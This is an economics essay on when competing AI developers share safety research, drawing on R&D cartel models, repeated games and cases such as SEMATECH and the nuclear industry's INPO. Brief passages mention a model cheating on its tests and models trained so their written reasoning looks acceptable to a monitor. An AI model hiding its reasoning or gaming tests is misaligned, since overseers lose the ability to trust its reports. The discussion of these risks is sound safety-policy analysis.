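The firms in this model coordinate their research budgets but don't tell each other what they discover. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, separated the two decisions. Firms can set their budgets together, pool their results, do both or do neither. Following Hinloopen (1994), in *Subsidising Cooperative and Non-Cooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, one can represent pooling by setting β to 1. If the spillover would otherwise be 0.2, the worked example gives:

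| Arrangement | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's production cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 26.3 | 31.6 | 1,231 |
| Joint budgets only | 15.9 | 19.0 | 1,323 |
| Pooled results only | 14.3 | 28.6 | 1,633 |
| Joint budgets and pooled results | 40.0 | 80.0 | 2,000 |

Sharing research fully and setting research budgets jointly is best for firms and their customers, since lower costs lead to higher output and lower prices. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) also summarises the general result as lower prices and higher profits than either practice gives alone.

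If the two firms in this example pool results without agreeing on budgets, each does little more than half as much research as before, because it can use whatever the other discovers. Less duplication makes up for most of the loss, but not all of it. Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, shows that free cross-licensing, in which firms let one another use their discoveries without charge, lowers the amount of innovation even though it makes research more efficient. AI developers that promised to publish every safety finding might likewise do less safety research, unless they also promised to fund a certain amount of it.

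A firm can also break its promise to pool. If both firms have done their 14.3 units of research under the pooling arrangement and one withholds its results, of which only a fifth leak out, its profit for that period rises from 1,633 to 1,974, while its partner's falls to 1,038. If both return to separate research once the withholding is discovered, the grim-trigger formula gives 0.46 as the lowest discount factor at which keeping the promise pays. With a 10% interest rate and a one-year detection lag, the firms need to expect about a year and a half of further dealings.

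If the developers also set budgets jointly, each has more valuable results to withhold. Cheating then raises a developer's profit from 2,000 to 3,394, and cooperation requires a horizon of almost three years. The most profitable arrangement needs the longest horizon, at least for this kind of cheating. Two developers with a two-year horizon could sustain an exchange of results, but they could not also sustain joint budgets unless they found a way to detect withholding sooner.

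### How closely the partners compete

Research by one firm hurts another more when they sell similar products to the same customers. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) uses a model of a patent race to show how this affects decisions about joint research. In the model, a firm's research affects its rival through the rival's chance of winning and its gain or loss from coming second.

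Suppose winning is worth 10 to a firm, and losing to a rival leaves it 4 worse off than if nobody succeeded. One more unit of research raises a firm's chance of winning by ten percentage points and, because some of the knowledge leaks, its rival's chance by three. On average, the rival gains 0.3 from its own better chance of winning and loses 0.4 from the greater chance of being beaten, so the firms would do less research if they decided jointly how much to do. If their products were less similar and losing left a firm only 2 worse off, the rival would gain 0.1 on balance, and firms deciding jointly would do more research.

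In extreme cases, firms may prefer that none of them do research. With no spillover, the firms in the earlier example each earn 1,020 if they do research separately and 1,111 if neither does any. *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* (Amir, Garcia and colleagues) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma that benefits consumers. *Strategic R&D Cooperatives* (Hinloopen, 1998) notes that firms facing a winner-take-all race may collectively decide not to enter it.

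By this reasoning, AI developers that set research budgets jointly would tend to spend less on capability research, because it takes customers from rivals. That would amount to pacing, though competition authorities have good reason to suspect rivals that agree to innovate less. Joint decisions are more likely to increase spending on safety research, which takes fewer customers from rivals and may protect them from a shared disaster.

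### A disaster that would hurt every developer

The cost-reduction model can include such a disaster. Suppose each unit of research also reduces the rival's expected loss from a disaster by some amount, in addition to its effect on production costs. This extension is not in the original model, but the threshold follows from the same comparison. Joint decisions increase research if the rival's safety benefit is more than

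(1 − 2β)/(2 − β)

times the researching firm's own commercial gain from that unit.

This fraction is one half with no spillover, one third with a spillover of 0.2, and one eighth with a spillover of 0.4. The danger of a shared disaster can therefore make a joint programme worthwhile even when little knowledge leaks and the partners compete for the same customers.

A disaster also changes the decision to give away a finding that already exists. Suppose a developer would lose *D* if a rival's system caused a disaster, and sharing the finding lowers the chance of that by *r*. If keeping the finding secret has a commercial value of *K*, the developer should share it whenever

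*rD* > *K*.

For instance, if sharing a finding lowers a developer's chance of losing $200 billion by a tenth of a percentage point, sharing is worth $200 million to that developer. If secrecy is worth $50 million, the developer should publish at once, whatever its timeline and even if its rival never shares anything back. If secrecy is worth $500 million, it has reason to share only if it expects at least $300 million of useful knowledge in return. A longer timeline matters in cases like the second, where self-interest covers only part of the cost of sharing and reciprocity has to cover the rest.

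The same danger can lead developers to do too little safety research. If each considers only its own losses, it ignores how much its research would benefit its rivals and the public. Sharing a finding is then easy, but every developer would rather someone else did the research and paid for it.

### Findings that also raise capabilities

The inequality is based on the assumption that a safety finding makes a rival's system safer and does nothing else. Some findings come close to this. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon does not make the model better at writing software.

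Training from human feedback is the standard example of safety research that also made language models far more useful. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers worked on the method as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT.

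If a finding also helps a rival advance, and the faster race raises the chance of a disaster by *h*, the condition becomes

(*r* − *h*)*D* > *K*.

When *h* is larger than *r*, sharing makes a disaster more likely, so a developer that takes the danger more seriously has more reason to keep the finding to itself. Two developers can agree that a disaster would be terrible but disagree about publishing because they have different estimates of how much a method will speed up the race.

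Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, explains how joint work can backfire. The model extends Tan's race, in which a system is more likely to be safe the longer it is researched before release. When two developers pool computing power, data or designs, both projects become more valuable and are released sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

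Kapelko's approximation can show how much a shared finding must improve safety to make up for that lost time. Suppose a deal makes each project 10% more valuable, and the projects' value grows by about 50% a year. The projects will then reach the point of release about 2.4 months earlier. With the learning rate used in the earlier example and five years of research, this lowers the chance of a safe system by about 1.5 percentage points. The deal makes the system safer only if what the partners learn from it raises that chance by more than this.

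Kapelko proposes that an independent matchmaker arrange such deals, charge a fee based on how much they accelerate the race, and spend the money on alignment research. Part of that research may itself improve capabilities, and if too much of it does, arranging more deals only makes the race faster. The proposal uses a measure from Ren and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Safetywashing*, compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their scores on general ability, and found that many safety benchmarks mostly track general ability. The measure shows which scores rise together, but it doesn't show what rivals would do with a method, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to publish it.

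### Findings that reveal a developer's plans

Some safety findings reveal sensitive information about the company that made them. A full account of why a model cheated on its tests may reveal how the developer trained it, how capable the next version is and when the company expects to release it. Rivals could use that information even if the safety finding itself were of no use to them. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that developers take this problem seriously.

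Developers can reveal less about their training plans by describing the fault without the training details, or by letting an outside evaluator check the evidence and report only the conclusion. They can also wait until they have released the model, when the training plan has lost most of its commercial value. A six-month delay does little harm if very powerful AI is ten years away, but if it is one year away, the delay uses up half the time for acting on the warning. Shorter timelines make it harder to protect a company's plans without making its findings less useful.

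### When each reply builds on the last

Grim trigger deters a rival from withholding research only if someone eventually notices. Developers may never learn that a rival kept back its best idea or passed on a misleading one. Economic theory offers another reason for rivals to be honest, even without the threat of punishment, because each may need the other's latest idea to produce the next one.

In one model, two companies take turns developing ideas. The first shares an idea, and the second finds an improvement with probability *p*. If the second shares its improvement, the first has the same chance of improving it further. Each new idea is worth *b* times as much as the one before, where *b* is less than 1. The companies compete for a fraction θ of their customers. When both know the same things, price competition eliminates their profits on those customers, and they earn money only from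 the rest.

A company that keeps its newest idea to itself ends the conversation and earns θ times the idea's value from the contested customers. If it shares, it can expect later ideas worth *pb* + (*pb*)² + (*pb*)³ and so on, relative to the one it gave away. This adds up to *pb*/(1 − *pb*), and the company profits from it only on the fraction 1 − θ of customers that it has to itself. Sharing is at least as good when

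(1 − θ) × *pb*/(1 − *pb*) ≥ θ,

which simplifies to

*pb* ≥ θ.

The conversation produces 1/(1 − *p*) ideas on average, so increasing *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the average from two ideas to five. If *b* is 0.95, the companies can then compete for up to 76% of their customers and still be honest, compared with 47.5% before.

The timeline affects *p*, because the race might end before a reply arrives. Suppose a rival could improve on an idea 80% of the time if the race lasted long enough, and *b* is 0.95. Allowing for the chance that the race ends first, the table shows the largest share of customers the two developers can compete for while still exchanging ideas honestly:

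| Expected horizon | Replies take six months | Replies take one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 70% |
| 2 years | 59% | 73% |
| 5 years | 69% | 75% |
| 10 years | 72% | 75% |

Quick replies again largely substitute for a long horizon. Researchers who talk every week could sustain an honest exchange even in a race where exchanging reports once a year would be pointless. In a winner-take-all race, where θ is close to 1, no horizon is long enough to sustain honest exchange.

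A long horizon also does nothing to keep companies honest if the ideas do not build on one another and lies go unnoticed until the end. A company can then lie and still receive every idea it expects from its rival, so it always prefers to mislead. This suggests that developers should exchange work that needs a response rather than lists of finished findings. For example, one company might publish a method for detecting deception and a rival might find a way to defeat it, which the first company needs to know before it can improve the method.

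The reasoning also predicts that the best ideas will stay in small groups. After talking to one rival, a company must decide whether to start a new conversation with a third company, which means giving away everything the first conversation produced in the hope of getting one more idea. If *b* is 0.95, *p* is 0.5 and θ is 0.1, it will start the new conversation if the first produced six or fewer ideas, but not if it produced more. Two leading developers might then trade detailed safety work with each other while smaller companies, whose systems could also cause a disaster, receive only the rough early versions.

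### Why more time can delay a joint project

In a joint project to build a safety tool, unlike in a conversation, every partner benefits once any of them succeeds. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies such projects when partners cannot see how hard the others are working and nobody knows whether the project is possible. Each partner works less than it should, and also puts work off in the hope that someone else will finish first. Adding partners lengthens the expected delay. The paper finds that a deadline helps, but better monitoring of effort does not necessarily help.

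A small example shows how a longer horizon can slow a project down. Suppose either of two developers could build a tool that is worth 6 to each of them, at a cost of 4 to whichever one builds it. Each would rather build it than go without, but would prefer the other to do it. If the tool becomes worthless when the race ends, interest is 10%, and the two are equally stubborn, the standard waiting game gives these results:

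| Arrangement | Chance that someone builds the tool | Average wait if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year horizon, no deadline | 55% | 11 months |
| 20-year horizon, no deadline | 75% | 5 years |
| A single chance to decide now | 56% | None |

The longer horizon makes the tool more likely to exist eventually, but raises the average wait from under a year to five years. A deadline that forces an immediate decision gives about the same chance of success as the two-year horizon, with no wait. The deadline works only if the developers believe it is final, because either of them would still gain by building the tool after it passed. A contract splitting the cost in advance would do better than any of these arrangements, since each developer would pay 2 and receive 6.

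Deadlines can also discourage partners from sharing their findings. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models partners who see only their own successes and choose when to reveal them. Unsuccessful partners leave the work to others when the deadline is far away, and when it is close, successful partners hide their results so that the others keep working. The best deadline is short enough to discourage free riding without causing too much concealment.

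These results apply to the project's deadline, which partners can choose, not to the date when very powerful AI arrives. Developers who expect to deal with each other for decades can still set a six-month deadline for a shared test. Their long relationship would make their promises credible, while the short deadline would discourage them from putting off the work.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

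Stafford and Trager study a deal in which the leader in an AI race could trade knowledge for the restraint that pacing requires. The deal is between two states and covers knowledge about AI in general, so it does not model the sharing of safety research alone.

In every period, each side can pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. One discovery will eventually prove to be transformative AI, which decides the race, but nobody knows which one. Under the deal, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one piece of older knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently.

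The leader can then be sure of reaching the breakthrough first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The leader shares only what it has already tried, so the laggard avoids the leader's mistakes.

Paying the laggard to stop may not work as well as sharing knowledge with it. The leader would pull further ahead while it paid, until the laggard had no realistic chance of catching up and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would return to the race before that point, so the deal could fail from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to be a credible threat, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal.

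The gap between the leader and the laggard can determine whether a deal is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, both sides accept a deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. Higher stakes for the final breakthrough can make a deal possible, because the leader then has more to lose from even a small chance of being overtaken.

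A distant finish helps a deal in which the laggard gives up the final prize in return for a stream of knowledge, because the stream is worth more if it lasts longer. Sharing knowledge sustains the deal where payments would fail if ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is far away. A distant finish can also make the deal hold when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research in secret, because the laggard would have to fund many periods of hidden work and any accident would expose that work.

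Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The original American and Soviet draft didn't offer this access, and negotiators added it after other states objected. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances and security guarantees also helped limit the number. Some studies have found that states given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Sharing AI knowledge could have the same effect if it brought the laggard closer to building the system it had promised not to build.

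The laggard's side of the bargain is harder for companies to accept than for states. A state that gives up a weapon still has an economy, but an AI developer that stops building better models may have nothing left to sell. Competition authorities would also scrutinize any form of compensation that kept a rival out of the market. In a narrower and perhaps more realistic deal, the leader would share its protections against misuse and the laggard would agree not to release models without them.

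### Openness and the leader's margin

The leader in that deal is careful to keep its lead. Nick Bostrom (2017) explains why a lead can help safety in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months making its system safer and still finish first. If it has published so much that its rivals are only one month behind, it could lose the race by taking any precaution that requires more than a month.

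Bostrom therefore distinguishes between kinds of openness. He thinks openness about safety methods and a developer's goals is probably good, but openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as the most dangerous systems arrive. Safety methods can be hard to separate from other scientific results. Training from human feedback, for example, was a safety method that also made products better.

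A narrow lead is less of a problem if rivals will show restraint when others do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. The size of the lead matters most to a leading developer that expects to be careful alone.

How much of its lead a developer loses by publishing depends on how soon the race will end. If rivals would work out a method themselves within two years, publishing it ten years before the end hardly changes the final gap. Publishing it one year before the end could give them a method they would otherwise not have had in time. A developer with a long timeline can therefore publish work that improves both safety and capabilities with little loss to its lead, while one that expects the race to end soon has reason to be more selective.

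## What past research races and consortia show

Most of the payoffs in these models are invented, and the race to very powerful AI is not over. Other fields have faced parts of the same problem for much longer. Drug companies and biologists have competed to make discoveries first, chip makers have pooled their research, and the owners of American nuclear plants have shared safety information for decades.

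### Whether drug companies race

Economics textbooks often illustrate research races with two drug companies trying to patent the same molecule. In the usual models, each company has to spend more whenever the other does, until the race costs as much as the patent is worth.

Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, tested this with confidential records from ten pharmaceutical firms that together did about a quarter of the world's drug research. The records covered more than 17 years and showed spending on individual programmes, such as a single class of heart drug. To see whether the firms were racing, they checked whether each firm spent more when its rivals did, and whether it discovered less when its rivals discovered more, since fewer discoveries would be left.

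Rival drug firms' spending on similar programmes was only weakly related, and the relationship disappeared after adjusting for scientific advances that would have attracted every firm at the same time. A firm's spending depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before. In his chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), a book on the drug industry, Cockburn reports that a firm whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was about 2% more productive itself. The firms seem to have learned from one another's results.

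Cockburn's explanation is that many companies can succeed in the same area of drug research. Squibb patented the first ACE inhibitor, a type of blood-pressure drug, in 1977, and at least 11 similar drugs followed. Patients respond differently to each, so a later drug can still be useful.

Ten firms is a small sample, and patents are an imperfect measure of success for companies that sell drugs. The study covers only drug discovery, and firms may behave differently when they develop and test drugs. The lack of a pattern in spending also doesn't prove that firms ignored their rivals. As Cockburn notes, a company that sees a competitor far ahead may give up. If some firms respond to a rival's spending by racing and others by withdrawing, these responses could cancel out in the averages.

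AI developers also now compete for many prizes, since they sell coding tools, chatbots and other products to many kinds of customer. The drug evidence suggests that this ordinary competition need not make them reckless or secretive. But that evidence is a poor guide to what they would do if they expected one final prize to outweigh all the others.

### Haste in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Journals require teams to deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Researchers can therefore compare the quality of work done under more and less competition, which is rarely possible in other fields.

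Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 newly solved protein structures. To estimate each structure's importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts known beforehand, such as how many papers had already discussed the protein. Structures ranked near the top by predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Teams finished the top-ranked structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

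Hill and Stein allowed for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to solve, and the result barely changed. The gap was still about half a standard deviation when they compared projects led by the same scientist. Quality fell much less with importance in publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to map a wide range of proteins and which published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The difference between these groups and others implies that competition lowered the quality of the most important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a cautious estimate.

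In a survey experiment, scientists in several fields who were told to imagine a more competitive project expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

The weakest point is the measure of competition. In a simple comparison, structures that two teams had actually raced to finish were no worse than the others. The large effects appear only when Hill and Stein predict competition from other features, such as whether the protein is human. They argue that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that many of those rivals never appear in the archive. This is plausible in such a secretive field, but the case against competition therefore rests on indirect measures.

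Later teams corrected most of the poor work. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. AI developers can also fix many faults after release, but if a system caused a catastrophe, they would have no chance to build a better version.

In the early days of structural biology, a custom let researchers avoid this haste. A team that announced it had grown crystals of a protein could usually count on others to leave that protein alone. Growing the crystals was the uncertain part of the work, so the team could then take its time over the rest. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

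The theory of repeated games predicts roughly this. A scientist who avoids working on a rival's protein gives up little while there are plenty of others to study, and can expect the same courtesy later. But the field was gaining competitors while it was running out of proteins, so its history doesn't show which of these changes ended the custom.

### What the second team keeps

Many race models assume that the loser gets nothing. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein measured what losing teams in structural biology received. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which rival teams had each deposited the same structure before the other's result became public.

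The research races were far from winner-take-all. Journals still published about 85% of the losing projects, and the losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, or 44% of their combined total. But scientists on the losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and newcomers 34% fewer.

Scientists expected losing a race to be much more damaging and more likely than it was. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average thought that a losing paper would receive 59% fewer citations than the winning one, or 29% of the two papers' combined citations. The biologists also put the chance of losing a race between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, but the rate in the archive was about 3%.

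Misjudgements of this size could change how rivals behave. In the earlier 100-round race between two AI developers, safe development became the safer bet once the loser received a third of the final prize. A share of 44% exceeds that threshold, but 29% does not. The comparison is only illustrative because these are shares of citations, not money. Still, developers might take fewer risks if they had better evidence about what happens to companies that come second.

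Reputation also affected how credit was divided. A well-known team that beat an obscure one received 65% of the citations, but an obscure team that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the team it had beaten. If customers favor well-known AI companies in the same way, an established developer loses less by arriving second than a newcomer does, and so has less reason to cut corners.

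These figures come from races in which both teams had already finished the research. Teams that lose earlier probably do worse. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper from a team that had lost before submitting it, and teams that lost before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit one. Some beaten teams must also have abandoned projects that never reached the archive. A developer that fell behind halfway through an expensive training run would be more like the teams that lost early than those that lost by a few weeks.

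### Chip makers and Japanese consortia

In 1987, 14 leading American semiconductor companies that were losing market share formed SEMATECH, a research consortium that received $100 million a year from the federal government. It is a well-known case of direct competitors paying for research together.

In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) examined how membership affected the companies' own research spending. They considered two possibilities, which they called "commitment" and "sharing" in an earlier version of the paper. A consortium might commit its members to research that each would otherwise leave to the others, which should raise their spending. Or it might let them share work that each had been doing separately, which should lower it.

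A study of company accounts from 1971 to 1993 found that members of SEMATECH, a US semiconductor research consortium, spent less on research relative to their sales, and concluded that the consortium had mainly reduced duplicated research. The effect on spending was small, and *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later review of the evidence, notes that it was only marginally statistically significant.

The result comes from a single consortium whose members chose to join, and it measures spending rather than research output. Members might have spent less because they stopped repeating one another's experiments, or because each relied on the others to do the work. In the earlier worked example, firms that pooled their findings without agreeing on budgets cut their research almost in half.

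If five developers share one safety test instead of each building it, they can use the money saved to build four others, and everyone gains. If they move that money to capability research instead, they know no more about safety than before, and the race speeds up. A safety consortium would therefore need to track what its members spend on safety outside the consortium as well as what they pay into it.

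Japan's government sponsored enough research consortia to compare them. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002) studied 145 of them, counting the patents that member firms obtained in each consortium's field before, during and after they took part. An earlier analysis of the same consortia had found that firms that frequently joined spent more on research and got more out of it, so membership does not always reduce spending, even though it seems to have done so at SEMATECH.

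Consortia did better when members' research had more potential to spill over to other members, and when they concentrated on basic research. They did worse when members sold competing products, although this relationship was weak. All three results are consistent with the theory of spillovers. However, they are associations, and the government may have sponsored the projects that were already most promising. Patents also miss useful results that firms choose not to patent.

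Leading AI developers would find two of these conditions easier to meet than the third, because much safety research is basic and hard to keep secret, but the developers compete for the same customers. The Japanese evidence therefore favours joint work on general questions, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning, over joint work on safeguards for a particular product. It gives little reason to think that rivalry alone would make joint work fail.

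### Joint research that helps rivals collude

Regular meetings help rivals trust one another, and rivals can use that trust to raise prices as well as to do research. Two studies look for signs of such collusion in American research joint ventures.

In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014) studied what happened to the market shares of firms in joint research ventures. Successful joint research should make the firms more competitive and raise their market share. If they instead use the venture to keep prices high, they will lose some customers to firms outside it, so a fall in the members' market share is a sign of collusion. They found this sign in large networks of direct competitors that belonged to several ventures at once.

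The study infers collusion from sales and does not observe price fixing directly. Firms could also have lost customers because their joint research went badly, although the study adjusts for differences in research spending and for firms' own choice to join. Its findings also support the theory of repeated dealings, because the firms with the most links to one another seem to have cooperated most, though in a way that harmed their customers. A network of joint safety projects among the same few AI developers could make their safety promises more credible but also raise their prices.

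In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Sovinsky used a 1993 change to the American leniency programme, which protects a cartel member that confesses, to test whether firms join research ventures to collude. The change made confession more attractive and secret price-fixing riskier, but left the scientific benefits of joint research unchanged. If firms join ventures only for the research, the change should not affect how often they join, as IPdigIT's *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion* (2013) explains.

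It did affect them. Sovinsky matched ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 with company-level data and found that the chance of joining fell by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications firms and 33% among petroleum refiners. A 2019 version of the study gives an average fall of 30%.

Sovinsky is suitably careful in describing the results as consistent with collusion. Every firm faced the new policy at the same time, so other changes in the mid-1990s could account for some of the fall. Honest firms may also have become more nervous about meeting their rivals once the authorities were pursuing cartels more actively. In that case, part of the 41% is useful research that companies gave up, and we can't tell from the study how large that part is.

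### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and share what each had learned. The companies pay for it, and its inspectors include experienced plant operators, who know where problems are likely to be.

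Joseph Rees interviewed well over a hundred people for *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of nuclear safety after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards, in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was a powerful force. The book's title fairly summarizes why the companies cooperated, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every nuclear plant in the country.

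Nuclear plant owners were also tied together financially. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, a critic of the federal regulator, says this makes plant owners one another's insurers and calls it a "suicide pact". He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that insurance is almost impossible for a plant to get without it.

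Like an AI developer, a nuclear power company had reason to share a safety finding if the loss it could expect to avoid was greater than the value of keeping the finding secret. The Price-Anderson Act made a disaster at one company's plant more expensive for all the others. Secrecy was worth little because most power companies in 1979 were the only suppliers in their areas and charged prices approved by state officials, so they didn't lose customers when another company's plant became safer.

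The long life of nuclear plants further raised the cost of a disaster. The federal government licensed reactors for up to 40 years, so their owners had decades of income to lose. At an interest rate of 10%, losing $100 million a year for 30 years is equivalent to losing about $940 million today, compared with about $250 million if the losses last three years. The longer horizon therefore made safety information worth sharing even if nobody retaliated against a company that kept it secret.

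AI developers have some of these conditions, but not the ones that are easiest to enforce:

| What supported INPO | Nuclear plant owners | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One accident would hurt everyone | Yes, through public reaction and shared liability | Partly, through public reaction but without shared liability |
| Long-lived assets | Yes, plants with licences of up to 40 years | Mostly no, since new models replace old ones within months |
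| Little competition for customers | Yes, in 1979 | No |
| A regulator that can close a plant | Yes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No equivalent in the United States |
| Insurers that expect membership | Yes | No |

Amodei's response to the Hugging Face attack suggests that developers already recognise the first condition. But an AI developer that ignores a rival's accident keeps its customers and its right to operate, while a nuclear plant owner that left INPO would have had trouble insuring its reactor.

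INPO is only one case, and no comparable group of plants operated without it. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience every year, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Devanney gives most of the credit to the industry's own inspectors and very little to the regulator. But companies may have listened to INPO because the regulator might step in if they did not. If Devanney is right, AI developers could reproduce much of INPO's success by insuring one another. If the regulator mattered more, they would also need a government prepared to step in.

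### Whether the years or the prizes matter

These studies compared important proteins with obscure ones, close competitors with distant ones, and companies before and after a change in the law. None of them varied how long rivals expected to keep competing, so the claim that a longer horizon leads rivals to share more safety research still depends on theory and on laboratory games played by students.

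The historical evidence suggests that rivals cooperate more when they expect many more prizes of similar value, which is not quite the same as expecting many more years. Drug companies had new diseases and new molecules to work on after each discovery, and they learned from one another instead of racing. Structural biologists respected one another's claims while there were plenty of proteins to solve. Ten years that end in one decisive breakthrough might do less for cooperation than three years of separate product launches, each with its own customers and profits.

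INPO could provide a more direct test, because its members' plants have had very different remaining lifetimes. Researchers could check whether companies reported fewer problems, or sent fewer experienced staff on inspections, as their last reactor approached retirement. If they did, the plants' long lives were an important reason members cooperated, and AI developers with short timelines would find INPO hard to copy. If companies with two years left were as open as those with thirty, shared liability and insurance probably mattered more, and developers could adopt those even if they expected the race to end soon.

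## What developers have done as timelines shortened

Rivals' expected horizon did not change sharply in any of those industries while researchers were watching. It has among AI developers, as many forecasters have moved their expected dates for very powerful AI from decades away to a few years away. Developers shared more as those dates moved closer, although they should have shared less if a shorter horizon discourages cooperation. In 2026 they also began to discuss slowing down together.

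### What developers have shared

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about flaws that an attacker could exploit, attempts to misuse or break into AI systems, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many reports the members make or how frank the reports are. When a member reports nothing, the others can't easily tell whether it has found nothing or is withholding something.

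Four months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second system can read that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The paper warns that developers could easily lose this safeguard, for example by training models to make their reasoning look acceptable or by adopting designs that let them reason without words. It recommends that developers measure how readable the reasoning is and consider this when training and releasing models. These recommendations are not binding, and if wordless reasoning turned out to be more efficient, a developer that kept its models' reasoning readable would have less efficient models than rivals that had given up the safeguard.

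In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards switched off, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better, but that the general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

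Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that this exercise covered only models already on sale, and suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Commercial secrecy would explain it equally well. Either company could have bought access to the other's released models, so each conceded little by taking part, beyond lifting safeguards and risking an embarrassing result. The tests also came too late to prevent a faulty release, and they did not cover the unreleased systems behind the most serious incidents of 2026.

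Safety practices also spread through hiring. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies almost always take an interest in the practice. If he is right, developers copy one another's safety work partly because they compete for staff, and this copying requires neither trust nor a long horizon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that a company that races in order to set a good example also encourages others to race.

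Developers gave up little through any of this sharing. By the earlier reasoning, a developer should share a finding whenever the expected loss it prevents is larger than the value of keeping it secret, whatever the developer's timeline. A paper about readable reasoning or a test of last year's models probably meets that condition in 2025 and would have met it if developers had expected a thirty-year timeline. The growth of this kind of sharing is therefore weak evidence against the simple thesis, which matters most where cooperation requires developers to give up a lot.

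### A promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

OpenAI would compete while the finish was distant and cooperate when it was near, which reverses the simple thesis. The reasoning rests on how clear it is who will win, not on retaliation. Far from the finish, nobody knows which project will win, so a company that stepped aside might be helping the wrong one. Close to it, a developer that is clearly behind has little chance of winning but can still make the outcome worse by pushing the leader to hurry.

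Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs can be used to work out when a lagging company does better by helping the leader than by racing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 30% if the laggard keeps racing and 10% if it helps. If racing gives the laggard a 20% chance of finishing first, helping is better whenever *e* is below about 0.59. If the two companies are level, *e* has to be below about 0.36. The clause is therefore hardest to follow for a company that is nearly level with its rival, and it works best between companies that don't much mind losing to each other.

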